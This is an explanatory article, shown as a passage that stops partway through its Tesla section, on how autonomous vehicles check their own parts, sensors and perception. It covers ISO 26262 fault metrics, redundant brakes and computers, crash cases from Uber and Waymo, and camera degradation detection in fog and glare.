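# Self-diagnostics in autonomous vehicles: what onboard checks catch, what they miss, and whether they can replace human oversight

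## What an autonomous vehicle checks about itself

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that drives itself for part or all of a trip, using hardware and software called the automated driving system. While that system drives, other programs and circuits, called monitors, check parts of the vehicle. They test whether the brakes respond, the computers run fast enough, each camera still delivers images, and the software's model of the road can be trusted. The combined work of the monitors is called self-diagnostics.

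Ordinary cars have had self-diagnostics for decades. When a warning light comes on, the driver decides whether to pull over, book a repair or ignore it. In a vehicle without a driver, other software has to act on the result of the check.

### One cycle of the driving software

Trucks from the Californian company Kodiak AI, formerly Kodiak Robotics, are a convenient example because the company has publicly described its software. Its 2026 investor prospectus describes a cycle that repeats ten times a second. Suppose one of these trucks is on a highway and a broken-down car is on the right shoulder ahead.

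The cycle begins with sensing. Cameras record images, radars measure distance and speed with radio waves, and lidars measure distance with laser pulses. Kodiak mounts all three in pods at the side mirrors, with overlapping fields of view, so more than one sensor should detect the car.

Perception comes next. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, turn the raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary car on the shoulder 150 metres ahead. Localisation works out where the truck is, which way it points and how fast it moves. A mistake of a metre or two at this stage could place the stopped car in the truck's lane. Prediction then estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. The car will probably stay where it is, but somebody may get out.

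Planning chooses a path and a speed. According to Kodiak Robotics' *First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for police and fire crews, the truck should change lanes to pass a vehicle on the shoulder if practicable, and otherwise slow down in its lane. Control then converts the plan into commands to the throttle, brakes and steering, and the cycle starts again. At 75 mph, the highest posted limit on the roads Kodiak designs its trucks for, the vehicle moves about 3.4 metres during each cycle.

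Kodiak runs several neural networks in parallel, so the stages do not run as strictly in sequence as this, but later stages still depend on earlier ones. In a design of this kind, the planner works largely from perception's output. If perception has labelled the stopped car as guardrail, the planner will compute a path that would be suitable for passing a guardrail, and later stages will not necessarily correct the mistake.

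### SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

Whether someone else might catch that mistake depends on the vehicle's level of automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels in a document called J3016. For self-diagnostics, it is more useful to distinguish the levels by who has to notice when something goes wrong than by how much of the driving the machine does, which is the usual explanation.

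At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. If a camera fails or the software doesn't detect a cyclist, the driver is supposed to see the danger and take over, even if the car gives no warning.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. The person may look away but must take over on request. The system therefore has to detect most problems itself, early enough for someone who was reading to look up, understand the situation and act. Under J3016, the person is still expected to react without a request to an obvious vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre.

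Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, quotes the J3016 definition of Level 4, under which the system does the driving and deals with its own failures "without any expectation that a user will respond to a request to intervene". The system must therefore detect that a part has failed or that conditions have moved outside its design domain, and then reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Waymo gives steering as an example. When the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force. A driverless car has to detect the failure in one part of the steering and keep enough control through another part to stop safely. Waymo reports that its early tests of systems that relied on human intervention convinced it to aim for Level 4. That choice removed the risk of an inattentive driver, but it also removed a person who could have noticed faults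 the monitors miss.

### Parts, picture and plan

A complete set of monitors would have to establish at least three things: whether the vehicle's parts work, whether it perceives the road correctly, and whether its plan is acceptable. Any one of these can go wrong while the other two are fine. In the example of the stopped car on the highway, a stone can smash a lidar. The perception software can misclassify the car as guardrail even when all the sensors work. Even when perception is correct, the planner can produce a path that passes the car at full speed with half a metre to spare.

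These checks differ a good deal in difficulty. Checking parts is the easiest, because engineers can specify in advance how a healthy part behaves. For example, oil pressure should stay within a range, a camera should deliver a set number of images per second, and a program should report back every few milliseconds. The monitor compares each reading with the specification.

An autonomous vehicle has no specification against which to check its perception of the road. Proving that perception has missed a car would require a correct list of the cars on the road, which the vehicle would already use for driving if it had one. An onboard monitor can only collect indirect evidence of trouble, such as an obstacle that the lidar detects but the camera doesn't, an object that vanishes between one cycle and the next, an image full of glare, or a scene unlike anything in the training data. Such evidence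 can justify suspicion, but its absence is a weaker reason for confidence because two sensors may miss the same thing.

Software can partly check a planned path by testing it against explicit rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from objects, staying out of the opposite lane, and following the assigned route. But it applies these rules to the vehicle's own picture of the road, so a path that keeps a safe distance from every detected object can still run into one the vehicle missed.

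### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Engineers call two of these cases faults and functional insufficiencies. A fault is a defect in a part, such as a broken wire, a stuck sensor, a dead camera or a crashed program. A functional insufficiency is a dangerous limit of a system in which every part works as designed. For example, a camera's software may overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing even though the lens is clean, the chip delivers its images on time and the neural network runs at its normal speed.

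Two international standards follow this division. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, a field known as functional safety. An engineer following the standard works out what could happen if, for example, a camera failed, then rates the hazard by how probable it is, how severe it is and how well the people involved could control it. That rating determines how strict the safety measures have to be. The controllability rating reflects the standard's origins in cars with drivers. A driverless vehicle has to make up for the lack of a driver's control through its own detection and response.

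ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means whether a system that behaves exactly as designed is safe in the conditions it will meet. One hazard it covers is a pedestrian the software overlooks. Engineers look for conditions that make the software overlook people, such as darkness, unusual postures or a bicycle pushed across the road, and judge how common they are. They then improve the system or restrict where it drives. Estimates of how often the camera breaks are of little use for this work. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by people.

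Neither standard fully covered driverless vehicles when Waymo wrote about them. Waymo called ISO 26262 an imperfect fit for a Level 4 system. The 2019 edition of ISO 21448 was written for driver assistance and included a warning that higher automation might need additional measures. ISO replaced that edition with a full standard in 2022. Waymo also used another method of analysis to look for hazards that arise from unexpected interactions between components. Some problems are hard to classify, such as mud on a lens, which makes the image useless without damaging the electronics.

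The best-known fatal crash without a fault happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report stated that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally and that there were "no faults or diagnostic messages". Yet the car's radar and lidar had registered her about six seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's (2018) account of the report. At around 40 mph a car covers more than 100 metres in six seconds, far more than it needs to stop on a dry road. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that the car had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking. The company relied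 on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but the report, as quoted by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, stated that "the system is not designed to alert the operator."

The preliminary report did not establish a probable cause, so it does not show how much the unstable classification, the disabled braking and the operator's attention each contributed. The car's component monitors reported no fault, and as far as the investigators could tell they were correct. The problems were in how the software interpreted the road and in how the designers allowed the car to respond. Perception software has improved greatly since 2018, but a check that finds no component faults is still no better evidence that the car is interpreting the road correctly.

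### What 10,000 evaluations a second cover

The best-known published figure for vehicle self-checks comes from Kodiak Robotics. In *Kodiak's fallback system enhances road safety* (2022), a press release for a public demonstration in which a truck pulled itself over after a failure, the company said its system evaluates more than 1,000 safety-critical processes and components ten times each second. No outside body appears to have verified this figure.

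The 2026 prospectus repeats the claim of "more than 1,000" in almost the same words, although the trucks have changed considerably. Kodiak was on its fourth generation in 2022, and *Kodiak taps AMD for its seventh-generation driverless truck platform* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the company selected AMD processors for its seventh in August 2026. The number of things worth checking has presumably changed too. The figure is best read as a rounded minimum that the company has never updated, and readers can learn little from it about how the monitoring has developed.

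Kodiak has not published the list of the thousand things its vehicles check, but it has given examples. The press release names the engine, oil levels, tyre pressure, sensors and software processes. In *Fallback*, an article on the company's website, Duvallet adds wiring, computers, out-of-specification sensor inputs and failed timing checks. Nearly all of these checks concern the condition of parts. Some of the software checks may go further, and the prospectus separately describes an AI model that helps to identify unfamiliar situations. Still, none of the published examples would obviously have raised an alarm in Tempe.

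Even for faults alone, the number of checks is a poor measure of what they catch. A more useful measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that the monitors detect. A hypothetical camera fails dangerously 100 times in a billion hours of operation, 40 times because it loses power and 60 times because the image freezes while the camera keeps sending it. Twenty different checks on the power supply would catch only the 40 power failures, giving 40% coverage. A single check that compares each image with the one before could catch the 60 frozen images, giving 60% coverage.

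Repeating the checks also does not help them catch failures they cannot recognise. The truck runs them ten times a second, so it can react within a few metres to a failure its monitors can recognise. But if a camera with a frozen image passes the power check once, it will pass all 36,000 repeats of that check in the next hour.

A monitor can also err, either by missing a dangerous condition or by raising a false alarm when nothing dangerous is wrong, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A tyre monitor that reacts to a small drop in pressure will stop trucks on cold mornings, while one that waits for a large drop will miss slow leaks. With many checks, false alarms add up quickly. Ten thousand evaluations a second are 36 million an hour, so if each had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the truck could expect 36 of them in every hour of driving. At one in a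 billion, it would still have about one every 28 hours, and each could send a loaded truck weighing up to 80,000 pounds onto the shoulder for no reason. Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row, but the monitor then reacts more slowly. A developer that adds checks must therefore also lower the false-alarm rate of each one, and the published count does not show whether Kodiak has done so by accepting more misses.

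Kodiak bases its case for safety on collision risk rather than on the count. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in June 2026 that the company estimates the expected rate of collisions of different severities, identifies the scenarios and driving-software failures that contribute most to it, and compares the result with human drivers. According to Kodiak AI, a second tool searches for rare situations that could end in a collision. Engineers do this work before and between trips, and it addresses dangers that a check of oil pressure or wiring cannot detect.

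Based on such work, the company already runs some trucks without a driver. Kodiak AI (2026) reported 35 trucks operating commercially with nobody in the cab at the end of the second quarter of 2026, all in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. It planned to start driverless highway service before the end of the year. Employees still staff a command centre around the clock, where they can see the health of each truck's driving system, and a truck that has pulled over waits for their instructions. Could onboard checks of perception and planning, as well as of components, become good enough that nobody would need to oversee the driving?

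## Checks on the engine, brakes, computers and wiring

Checks on a vehicle's parts rely on a few methods, most of which engineers developed long before driverless cars. Kodiak's thousand or so checks presumably apply these same methods to different sensors and programs. Each method catches some faults and misses others, so engineers usually combine several on one part.

### Sensor readings and messages

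The simplest method is a range limit, such as the one on oil pressure. A reading outside the range means either the engine or the sensor has a problem. Range limits also find many wiring faults. A common type of automotive sensor reports a voltage between 0.5 and 4.5 volts. If the signal wire touches the metal body of the vehicle, the voltage drops to zero, and if it touches the supply wire, the voltage rises to 5 volts. A healthy sensor produces neither value, so the monitor can distinguish a damaged wire from low oil pressure.

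A rate-of-change limit rejects readings that change faster than the measured quantity can. If the coolant temperature appears to jump by 40 degrees in a tenth of a second, the cause is much more likely to be a loose connector than the engine. But a wrong reading that is still plausible will pass both limits.

To catch a reading that is wrong but plausible, the vehicle needs a second source for the same quantity. Waymo (2020) says its vehicles carry two inertial measurement systems, which track the vehicle's motion along the road. They cross-check each other, and either can take over if the other has a fault. When two readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor can't identify which without more evidence, such as a third sensor that allows a majority vote.

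Readings travel between computers as messages on a shared network, and a message can get lost, arrive twice or change on the way. The sender therefore adds a counter, which goes up by one with each message, and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation. A gap in the counter means a message went missing, an unchanged counter means an old message arrived again, and a checksum that doesn't match means the contents changed. An eight-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so a randomly scrambled message still has a 1 in 256 chance of passing, and engineers use longer checksums for critical messages. These checks only protect the message in transit, so if a sensor measures the wrong pressure, the reading will still arrive with a correct counter and checksum.

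### Computers and memory

A crashed program can't report its own crash, so another program has to monitor it for heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals to show that the program is still running. *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021), a thesis on keeping a vehicle's electronic control units working after a failure, describes two versions. The monitored program either sends heartbeats unprompted or waits for the monitoring program to request each one, which takes twice as many messages.

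The program that monitors heartbeats can also hang. A watchdog timer detects this with a small circuit that counts down, and the software has to restart the count before it reaches zero. If the software hangs and doesn't restart the count, the circuit resets the processor or switches off its output. With a simple watchdog, a program stuck in a loop may keep restarting the count while doing nothing useful. Stricter watchdogs accept the restart only within a narrow time window, or require the software to solve a small calculation first.

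Electrical disturbances and radiation can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, typically 8 for every 64. The circuit uses these extra bits to find and correct a single flipped bit. It can report two flipped bits in a block but not correct them, and it may miss three or more.

A processor can also miscalculate even when its memory is fine. In a lockstep pair, two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs. Designers often delay one core by a couple of clock cycles so that a brief voltage dip doesn't hit both at the same step. If the outputs differ, the pair stops. Lockstep doesn't detect programming mistakes, because both cores run the same faulty instruction and produce the same result.

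Software can do a similar job without a second core. Schorn also covers a method called coded processing, in which the program stores numbers in a form that makes errors detectable. For instance, it might multiply every number by 7, storing 5 as 35. A flipped bit changes the stored number by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 7, so the result can't be a valid value. If 35 turns into 39, the program can detect the error. The method takes more memory and computing time.

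Some tests would be dangerous on the road, so the vehicle runs them before it sets off. It can apply each brake circuit in turn and watch the pressure, write test patterns to memory, or feed a monitor a false reading to see whether the alarm works. Start-up tests are especially useful for backups and monitors, which may otherwise fail unnoticed until the vehicle needs them. However, a robotaxi that starts in the morning and drives all day may carry a fault in its backup brakes for hours before the next test.

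### A brake-pressure sensor that sticks

A monitor has to find a fault soon enough for the vehicle to react. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible dangerous event if no safety mechanism activates. Detecting the fault and responding to it must together take less time than this interval.

These intervals are easier to judge as distances. At 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, a vehicle travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. The SAE document on automation levels uses phrases like "timely manner" instead of specific times, as Schorn points out, so engineers have to calculate the interval for each hazard from the speed, the traffic and the way the part fails.

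In this example, a driverless car has two separate brake circuits, each with its own control unit and power supply. The times and pressures are illustrative. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its control unit starts raising the brake pressure from 20 to 60 bar because traffic ahead is slowing. At that moment the main pressure sensor sticks at 20 bar. The control unit adjusts the pressure until the sensor shows the requested value, so it would keep adding pressure unless something stopped it. The car would brake much harder than planned, and the vehicle behind might hit it. The engineers have calculated a fault-tolerant time interval of 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels about 6 metres.

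For the first 20 milliseconds, the sensor appears healthy. A pressure of 20 bar is within range, and a constant value can't violate a limit on fast changes. The sensor's electronics keep sending the value in new messages, so the counters and checksums are correct too.

At 20 milliseconds, the true pressure has reached 35 bar. A second sensor in the same circuit reads this correctly, so the two sensors differ by 15 bar, more than the permitted 10. Because a single mismatch could be electrical noise, the monitor compares the sensors every 10 milliseconds and requires three mismatches in a row. It therefore confirms the fault at 40 milliseconds.

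The monitor doesn't have to identify which sensor is wrong. At 50 milliseconds, the first control unit switches off its own output and signals the fault. Engineers call such a unit fail-silent, because it either works correctly or does nothing. The second control unit, which has been receiving the same braking requests, now builds pressure in its own circuit, and the pressure reaches 60 bar by 150 milliseconds. The car has then travelled about 4.5 metres since the sensor stuck, and 50 milliseconds of the interval remain.

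Requiring three mismatches instead of one added 20 milliseconds, enough time for the vehicle to travel 60 centimetres. Requiring ten would add 90 milliseconds, so the second circuit would reach full pressure only after 220 milliseconds, exceeding the 200-millisecond limit.

Detection in this example also depends on the pressure changing. If the sensor had stuck while the pressure was steady at 20 bar, both sensors would have agreed, and the monitor could not have detected the fault until the pressure next changed.

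### Diagnostic coverage and the ISO 26262 targets

Diagnostic coverage is a ratio of two failure rates:

Diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ total dangerous failure rate

Suppose the pressure sensor fails dangerously 100 times in a billion hours of operation. At 99% coverage, the monitors detect 99 of those failures and miss 1. A range check might catch 60, and a comparison with the second sensor might catch another 39. The missed failure might come from damage to a connector that both sensors share.

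ISO 26262 sets targets according to the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, the strictest, which engineers commonly assign to hazards such as a loss of braking. The standard sets no numerical hardware targets for ASIL A and only recommends them for ASIL B.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
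| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours | under 100 | under 100 | under 10 |

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can cause the hazard on their own, either because no monitor covers the part or because the monitor misses the fault. It is similar to diagnostic coverage, but the two percentages aren't interchangeable. If a part fails 200 times in a billion hours, half of them harmlessly, and monitors detect 90 of the 100 dangerous failures, diagnostic coverage is 90%. The single-point fault metric is 95%, because the 10 undetected dangerous failures are 5% of all 200 failures. If a company quotes "95%" without naming the measure, readers can't tell how many dangerous failures go undetected.

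The latent-fault metric concerns hidden faults that do harm only in combination with another one, such as a defect in the backup brakes.

Parts with high diagnostic coverage can still add up to too many failures, so the standard also limits the failure rate. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance*, describes this measure as an estimate of how often random hardware failures will cause the hazard. If a braking function depends on 20 parts like the pressure sensor above, each with 99% coverage and 1 undetected dangerous failure per billion hours, the total is 20 per billion hours, at least twice what ASIL D allows.

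Even a function that meets the limit will fail occasionally in a large fleet. Four thousand robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day accumulate 14.6 million hours a year. At 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, the operator could expect about one failure every seven years from this hazard alone, and a vehicle has many hazards.

These numbers are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. According to *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, engineers must base coverage on failure rates from a recognised industry source, statistics from field returns or tests, or expert judgement. They list the ways a part can fail, estimate how often each happens, and decide which ones the monitors would detect. The standard's starting values include around 60% (low coverage) for a range check on a sensor and up to around 99% (high coverage) for a comparison of two inputs. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety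 mechanisms*, a conference presentation, recommends conservative first estimates for each section of a chip, followed by more accurate analysis where necessary.

That analysis often uses fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and seeing what happens. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes DefectSim, a program that puts one defect at a time into a simulated circuit, checks whether a safety-related function fails, and weights the results by how likely each defect is. This is better evidence than judgement alone, but engineers still have to supply the list of defects and their likelihoods, so a kind of failure missing from the list doesn't lower the coverage figure.

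The targets also apply only to random hardware failures. For programming mistakes, ISO 26262 sets requirements on how companies write, review and test software. A car can therefore reach 99% on the single-point fault metric and still have a bug in its brake software that no monitor would detect.

### Backup computers, brakes and steering

Detecting a fault in a driverless vehicle is of limited use unless another part can take over from the faulty one. Waymo's remote staff provide information but don't drive the car, so the backup has to be inside the vehicle, as Fox News put it in its account of the company's computers.

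The aerospace industry has long used three computers and a voter that passes on the majority result. Schorn gives the Boeing 777's flight computer as an example. Carmakers usually look for a cheaper design with two channels. They have a reasonable argument, since a car can normally reach a safe state sooner and more easily than an aircraft. Its designers therefore plan for a single fault and don't try to keep the trip going after a second one.

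In the two-channel designs that Schorn compares, the backup either runs all the time or stays switched off until it is needed. A running backup uses energy and wears out. One that is switched off has to start first, and a computer that took 30 seconds to start would leave a car at highway speed with nothing driving it for 900 metres. Some designs save money by giving the backup only enough capability to stop the vehicle.

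Schorn also built a laboratory demonstrator from existing automotive control units, injected faults, and measured how long the backup took to replace the main channel. He judged the times acceptable for real-world use. The experiment supports the basic principle, but a bench test can't reproduce years of vibration, heat and wear.

Waymo's account of its computers has changed since 2020. In that year's safety report, the company said that a secondary computer always ran in the background and would bring the vehicle to a safe stop if it detected a failure of the main one. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computing systems that "normally operate as one unit running full parallel workloads". If one has a fault, the company claims, the other "seamlessly takes over". Hidden faults in the second system should be easier to find when the car uses both systems every day. However,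 this design leaves open how well the car drives with only half its computing power.

Waymo makes similar claims for the rest of the vehicle. Its 2020 report lists a full second braking system and two steering motor drives with separate controllers and power supplies. It also lists two separate network paths for critical control messages and two independent power sources for the critical driving systems. In a paper on its safety methods from the same year, Waymo justified the extra brakes and steering by citing "the failure rates seen in available non-redundant systems". It said lower-level computers would apply the brakes if the main system failed completely.

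Heavy trucks need the same kind of duplication. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck Operation* (2021), Daimler Truck developed a version of its Freightliner Cascadia to meet more than 1,500 requirements from Waymo's freight business. Truck air brakes are already designed to fail safely, and Daimler added a second electronic control unit, which it said preserves full braking performance while the truck stops. The steering has two motors, and both receive the requested steering angle from the driving system, so the backup doesn't have to wait for new instructions when the first fails. Daimler also included a second communication network and a redundant low-voltage power supply.

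These are the companies' descriptions of how their designs should behave, not independent test results. Even if the designs work as described, the vehicle has no further backup once the second brake circuit has taken over, which is a good reason to stop soon rather than finish the trip. Duplication also helps little against a common-cause failure, such as a shared design flaw. One design that Schorn cites reduces this risk by using a different make of processor in each channel.

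### Faults that get through

A monitor that waits for several bad readings in a row can miss intermittent faults. Suppose a worn connector loses contact for one reading in every five. The monitor in the brake example, which required three consecutive mismatches, would never raise an alarm, and a technician who tests the connector in the depot may find it working.

One remedy is a running count that might rise by 5 for each bad reading, fall by 1 for each good one, and trigger an alarm at 15. With readings every 10 milliseconds, it would catch this connector at the eleventh bad reading, after half a second. That delay is short enough for sending the car for repair but could be far too long during hard braking. The same method would miss a connector that failed only once a minute, on rough roads, because the good readings in between would bring the count back to zero.

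Some wrong values also look valid for a long time. A sensor can drift too slowly to exceed a rate limit, and two sensors of the same age may drift together. Even a correct reading can be misleading. A brake pressure sensor may correctly read 60 bar while worn or overheated pads produce much less friction than usual. Software can look for this by comparing the car's deceleration with what the pressure should produce. But a slope, a wet road or a heavier load also changes the deceleration, so the check has to allow a wide margin and can miss a moderate loss of braking.

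Many mechanical parts have no sensor. Cars generally measure each wheel's speed, and often its tyre pressure, but not normally whether the wheel nuts are tight. Software may be able to infer a loose wheel from vibration or small irregularities in the wheel's speed, but this is less direct than reading oil pressure, and a rough road can produce similar signals.

On 31 May 2025, a Waymo car was carrying a passenger through Austin, Texas, at 34 mph when its front left wheel came off. The underside of the car hit the road, and the passenger reported a minor injury. These details come from Waymo's report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2025) and from the newsletter Understanding AI, which attributed the crash to a mechanical failure rather than the self-driving software. Neither account explains why the wheel came off or whether any onboard check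 had raised an alarm, so the crash isn't evidence that Waymo's monitors missed a warning sign, or that there was one to detect.

A second case occurred in August 2025, when a Waymo car in Los Angeles lost its rear left wheel at 22 mph, according to another *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). The wheel rolled across the oncoming lanes and hit a kerb. Waymo reported no injuries. In a third case, the loose wheel damaged a passenger car and a motorcycle, according to a further *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

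Understanding AI examined all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The Austin wheel loss was the only one it attributed to a mechanical failure. Broken parts therefore seem to have caused few of Waymo's serious crashes in that period. Good monitoring and backups could explain this, but so could reliable parts and careful maintenance. Crash reports don't include faults that monitors caught in time.

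Backups can't help much with a lost wheel either. A second computer can take over from the first within a fraction of a second, but a car has no spare wheel that can take over while it is moving. The best protection is to prevent the loss, which still depends heavily on the mechanics who fit the wheels and inspect them between trips.

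## Cameras and other sensors in glare, fog, dirt and smoke

A camera facing a low sun can pass every check on its power, timing and messages even when the part of the image that should show the road ahead is plain white. Engineers therefore add degradation detection, software that judges whether conditions such as glare, fog or dirt have made a working sensor unreliable.

Some conditions need no alarm because the car can deal with them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road safety regulator, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and the camera can adjust its exposure for some bright light. Degradation detection is for the conditions that remain, such as thick fog, airborne dust and glare too strong for the camera to correct.

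### Signs that a sensor is degraded

The simplest sign of glare is saturation. A basic digital camera records the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. It records 255 for any light brighter than the pixel can measure, so a white car in front of a white sky disappears. A monitor can count the pixels at or near the maximum and raise an alarm when there are too many.

Fog leaves few pixels saturated but reduces contrast, the difference between light and dark areas. Droplets scatter light from the sky into the lens and scatter light from distant objects away from it, so a dark car looks paler the further away it is. A standard formula called Koschmieder's law gives the contrast of a dark object against the sky at the horizon:

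C(d) = C₀ × e^(−kd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and k is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5% of C₀. That distance is about 3 ÷ k, so if k is 0.02, visibility is 150 metres, and a car 75 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. Software can estimate k by comparing how strongly nearby and distant lane markings contrast with the road, because in clear air the contrast should be similar.

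Low contrast doesn't always indicate a problem, since a snowy field has little contrast even on a clear day, as does the back of a grey lorry that fills the image. Measurements of the whole image can also miss a small problem in an important place. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A car 150 metres ahead is about 22 pixels wide and 18 high, or 0.02% of the image. A patch of glare could hide the car and barely change the average brightness. Designers can reduce this problem by dividing the image into tiles and giving more weight to those that show the road ahead.

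Dirt and water on the lens are harder to describe with a formula, so engineers often train a neural network to recognise them. People label thousands of images as clean, wet, muddy or blocked, and the network learns to score how likely each tile of the image is to be obscured. Movement also helps, because the scene shifts across the image as the car drives, while a splash of mud stays on the same pixels. This doesn't work when the car is standing still, and it can be misleading when a tile shows only clear sky.

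A classifier of this kind needs a cutoff, the score above which it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical test with 100 foggy images and 10,000 clear ones, a cutoff of 0.9 might catch 70 foggy images and wrongly flag 10 clear ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 might catch 95 foggy images but wrongly flag 300 clear ones. The better cutoff depends on what the car does with the alarm. A driver might tolerate a small symbol occasionally appearing on the screen by mistake, but not hard braking whenever the classifier mistakes a white sky for fog.

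Lidar allows a more direct check because it emits its own light. In clear air, most pulses aimed at the road or at buildings produce a return, a reflection that the sensor can measure. In fog, smoke or dust, some pulses reflect off particles a few metres away and fewer reach distant objects. The monitor can therefore count returns at each distance and look for a cluster of weak returns close to the car together with a drop in distant ones. Mud on the lidar's window makes returns disappear from the same directions all the time. A falling count can also have a harmless cause, such as an open field with little for the pulses to hit, or a wet road that reflects them away from the sensor like a mirror.

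### Comparison with another type of sensor

All these signs come from the sensor that may be degraded. A second type of sensor can provide better evidence, especially if the same weather affects it less. Automotive radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss because they are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide. If the radar tracks a vehicle 150 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing beyond 60 metres, the monitor can flag the camera as possibly degraded. Checking for such disagreements can also serve as a formal test of the whole perception system.

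Radar gives a coarser picture than a camera, wet snow can block it, and reflections from a bridge or a road sign can look like a stopped vehicle. Fog and smoke scatter laser light much as they scatter visible light, so lidar helps less in fog than its supporters sometimes suggest. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is roughly right for radar in fog but not for lidar.

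A car with only cameras has less to compare against. If it has several forward-facing cameras, comparing their images can reveal mud on one lens. But fog surrounds all the cameras at once, and a low sun can shine into every camera that faces it, so the cameras can fail for the same reason and still agree. The software can also check for changes over time, such as a vehicle ahead that suddenly vanishes without leaving the lane, but this doesn't work if fog hid the vehicle from the start.

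Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that the cars would be safer with cameras alone, because ordinary radar reduced the ratio of useful signal to noise once the cameras had become good enough. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, he conceded in private messages to the site's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said at the time that no such radar existed. Electrek disputes this and points to high-resolution radars already available.

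Musk's objection is strongest against letting radar control the brakes, since a false reflection from a bridge could stop the car on a highway. It is weaker against using radar only to check the cameras, because a false alarm might then cause only a warning or a small reduction in speed. But drivers may start to ignore a check that raises too many false alarms.

### When a correct alarm comes too late

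Once the monitor has recognised that the camera is unreliable, somebody still needs time to act. In a Level 2 car, that person is the driver. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, when the sun blinds its camera. A stopped car is 200 metres ahead. The driver takes 2 seconds to respond to an alarm and press the brake, during which the car covers 60 metres. On a dry road it then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

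30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

The driver therefore needs 60 + 64 = 124 metres. The car covers the remaining 76 of the original 200 metres in about 2.5 seconds, which is how long the monitor has to raise the alarm. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows what happens if the alarm comes earlier or later.

| Time from start of glare to alarm | Distance left at the alarm | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
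|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 170 m | 110 m | Stops 46 m short |
| 2.5 seconds | 125 m | 65 m | Stops less than 1 m short |
| 3.5 seconds | 95 m | 35 m | Hits the stopped car at about 45 mph |
| 5 seconds | 50 m | None | Hits the stopped car at 67 mph |

The monitor correctly detects that the camera is blinded in all four rows. A test that recorded only whether an alarm came before the impact would count them all as successes.

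On a wet road where the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, the braking distance rises to about 113 metres, and the monitor has less than a second to raise the alarm. If the driver has been looking at a phone and needs 4 seconds to react instead of 2, the monitor has about half a second even on a dry road. Waiting for several bad images before raising the alarm uses up some of that time.

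Fog is a different problem because the driver can't see far either. If a stopped car becomes visible at 80 metres, an attentive driver with the same reaction time and dry brakes can stop in time only from about 50 mph or less. The alarm therefore has to come early enough for the car to slow down before anyone sees an obstacle.

### Tesla's cameras and the NHTSA investigation

Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, described it that way in an email to Tesla and noted that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive.

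FSD relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move away from using cameras and radar together. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed a degradation detection system during that change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

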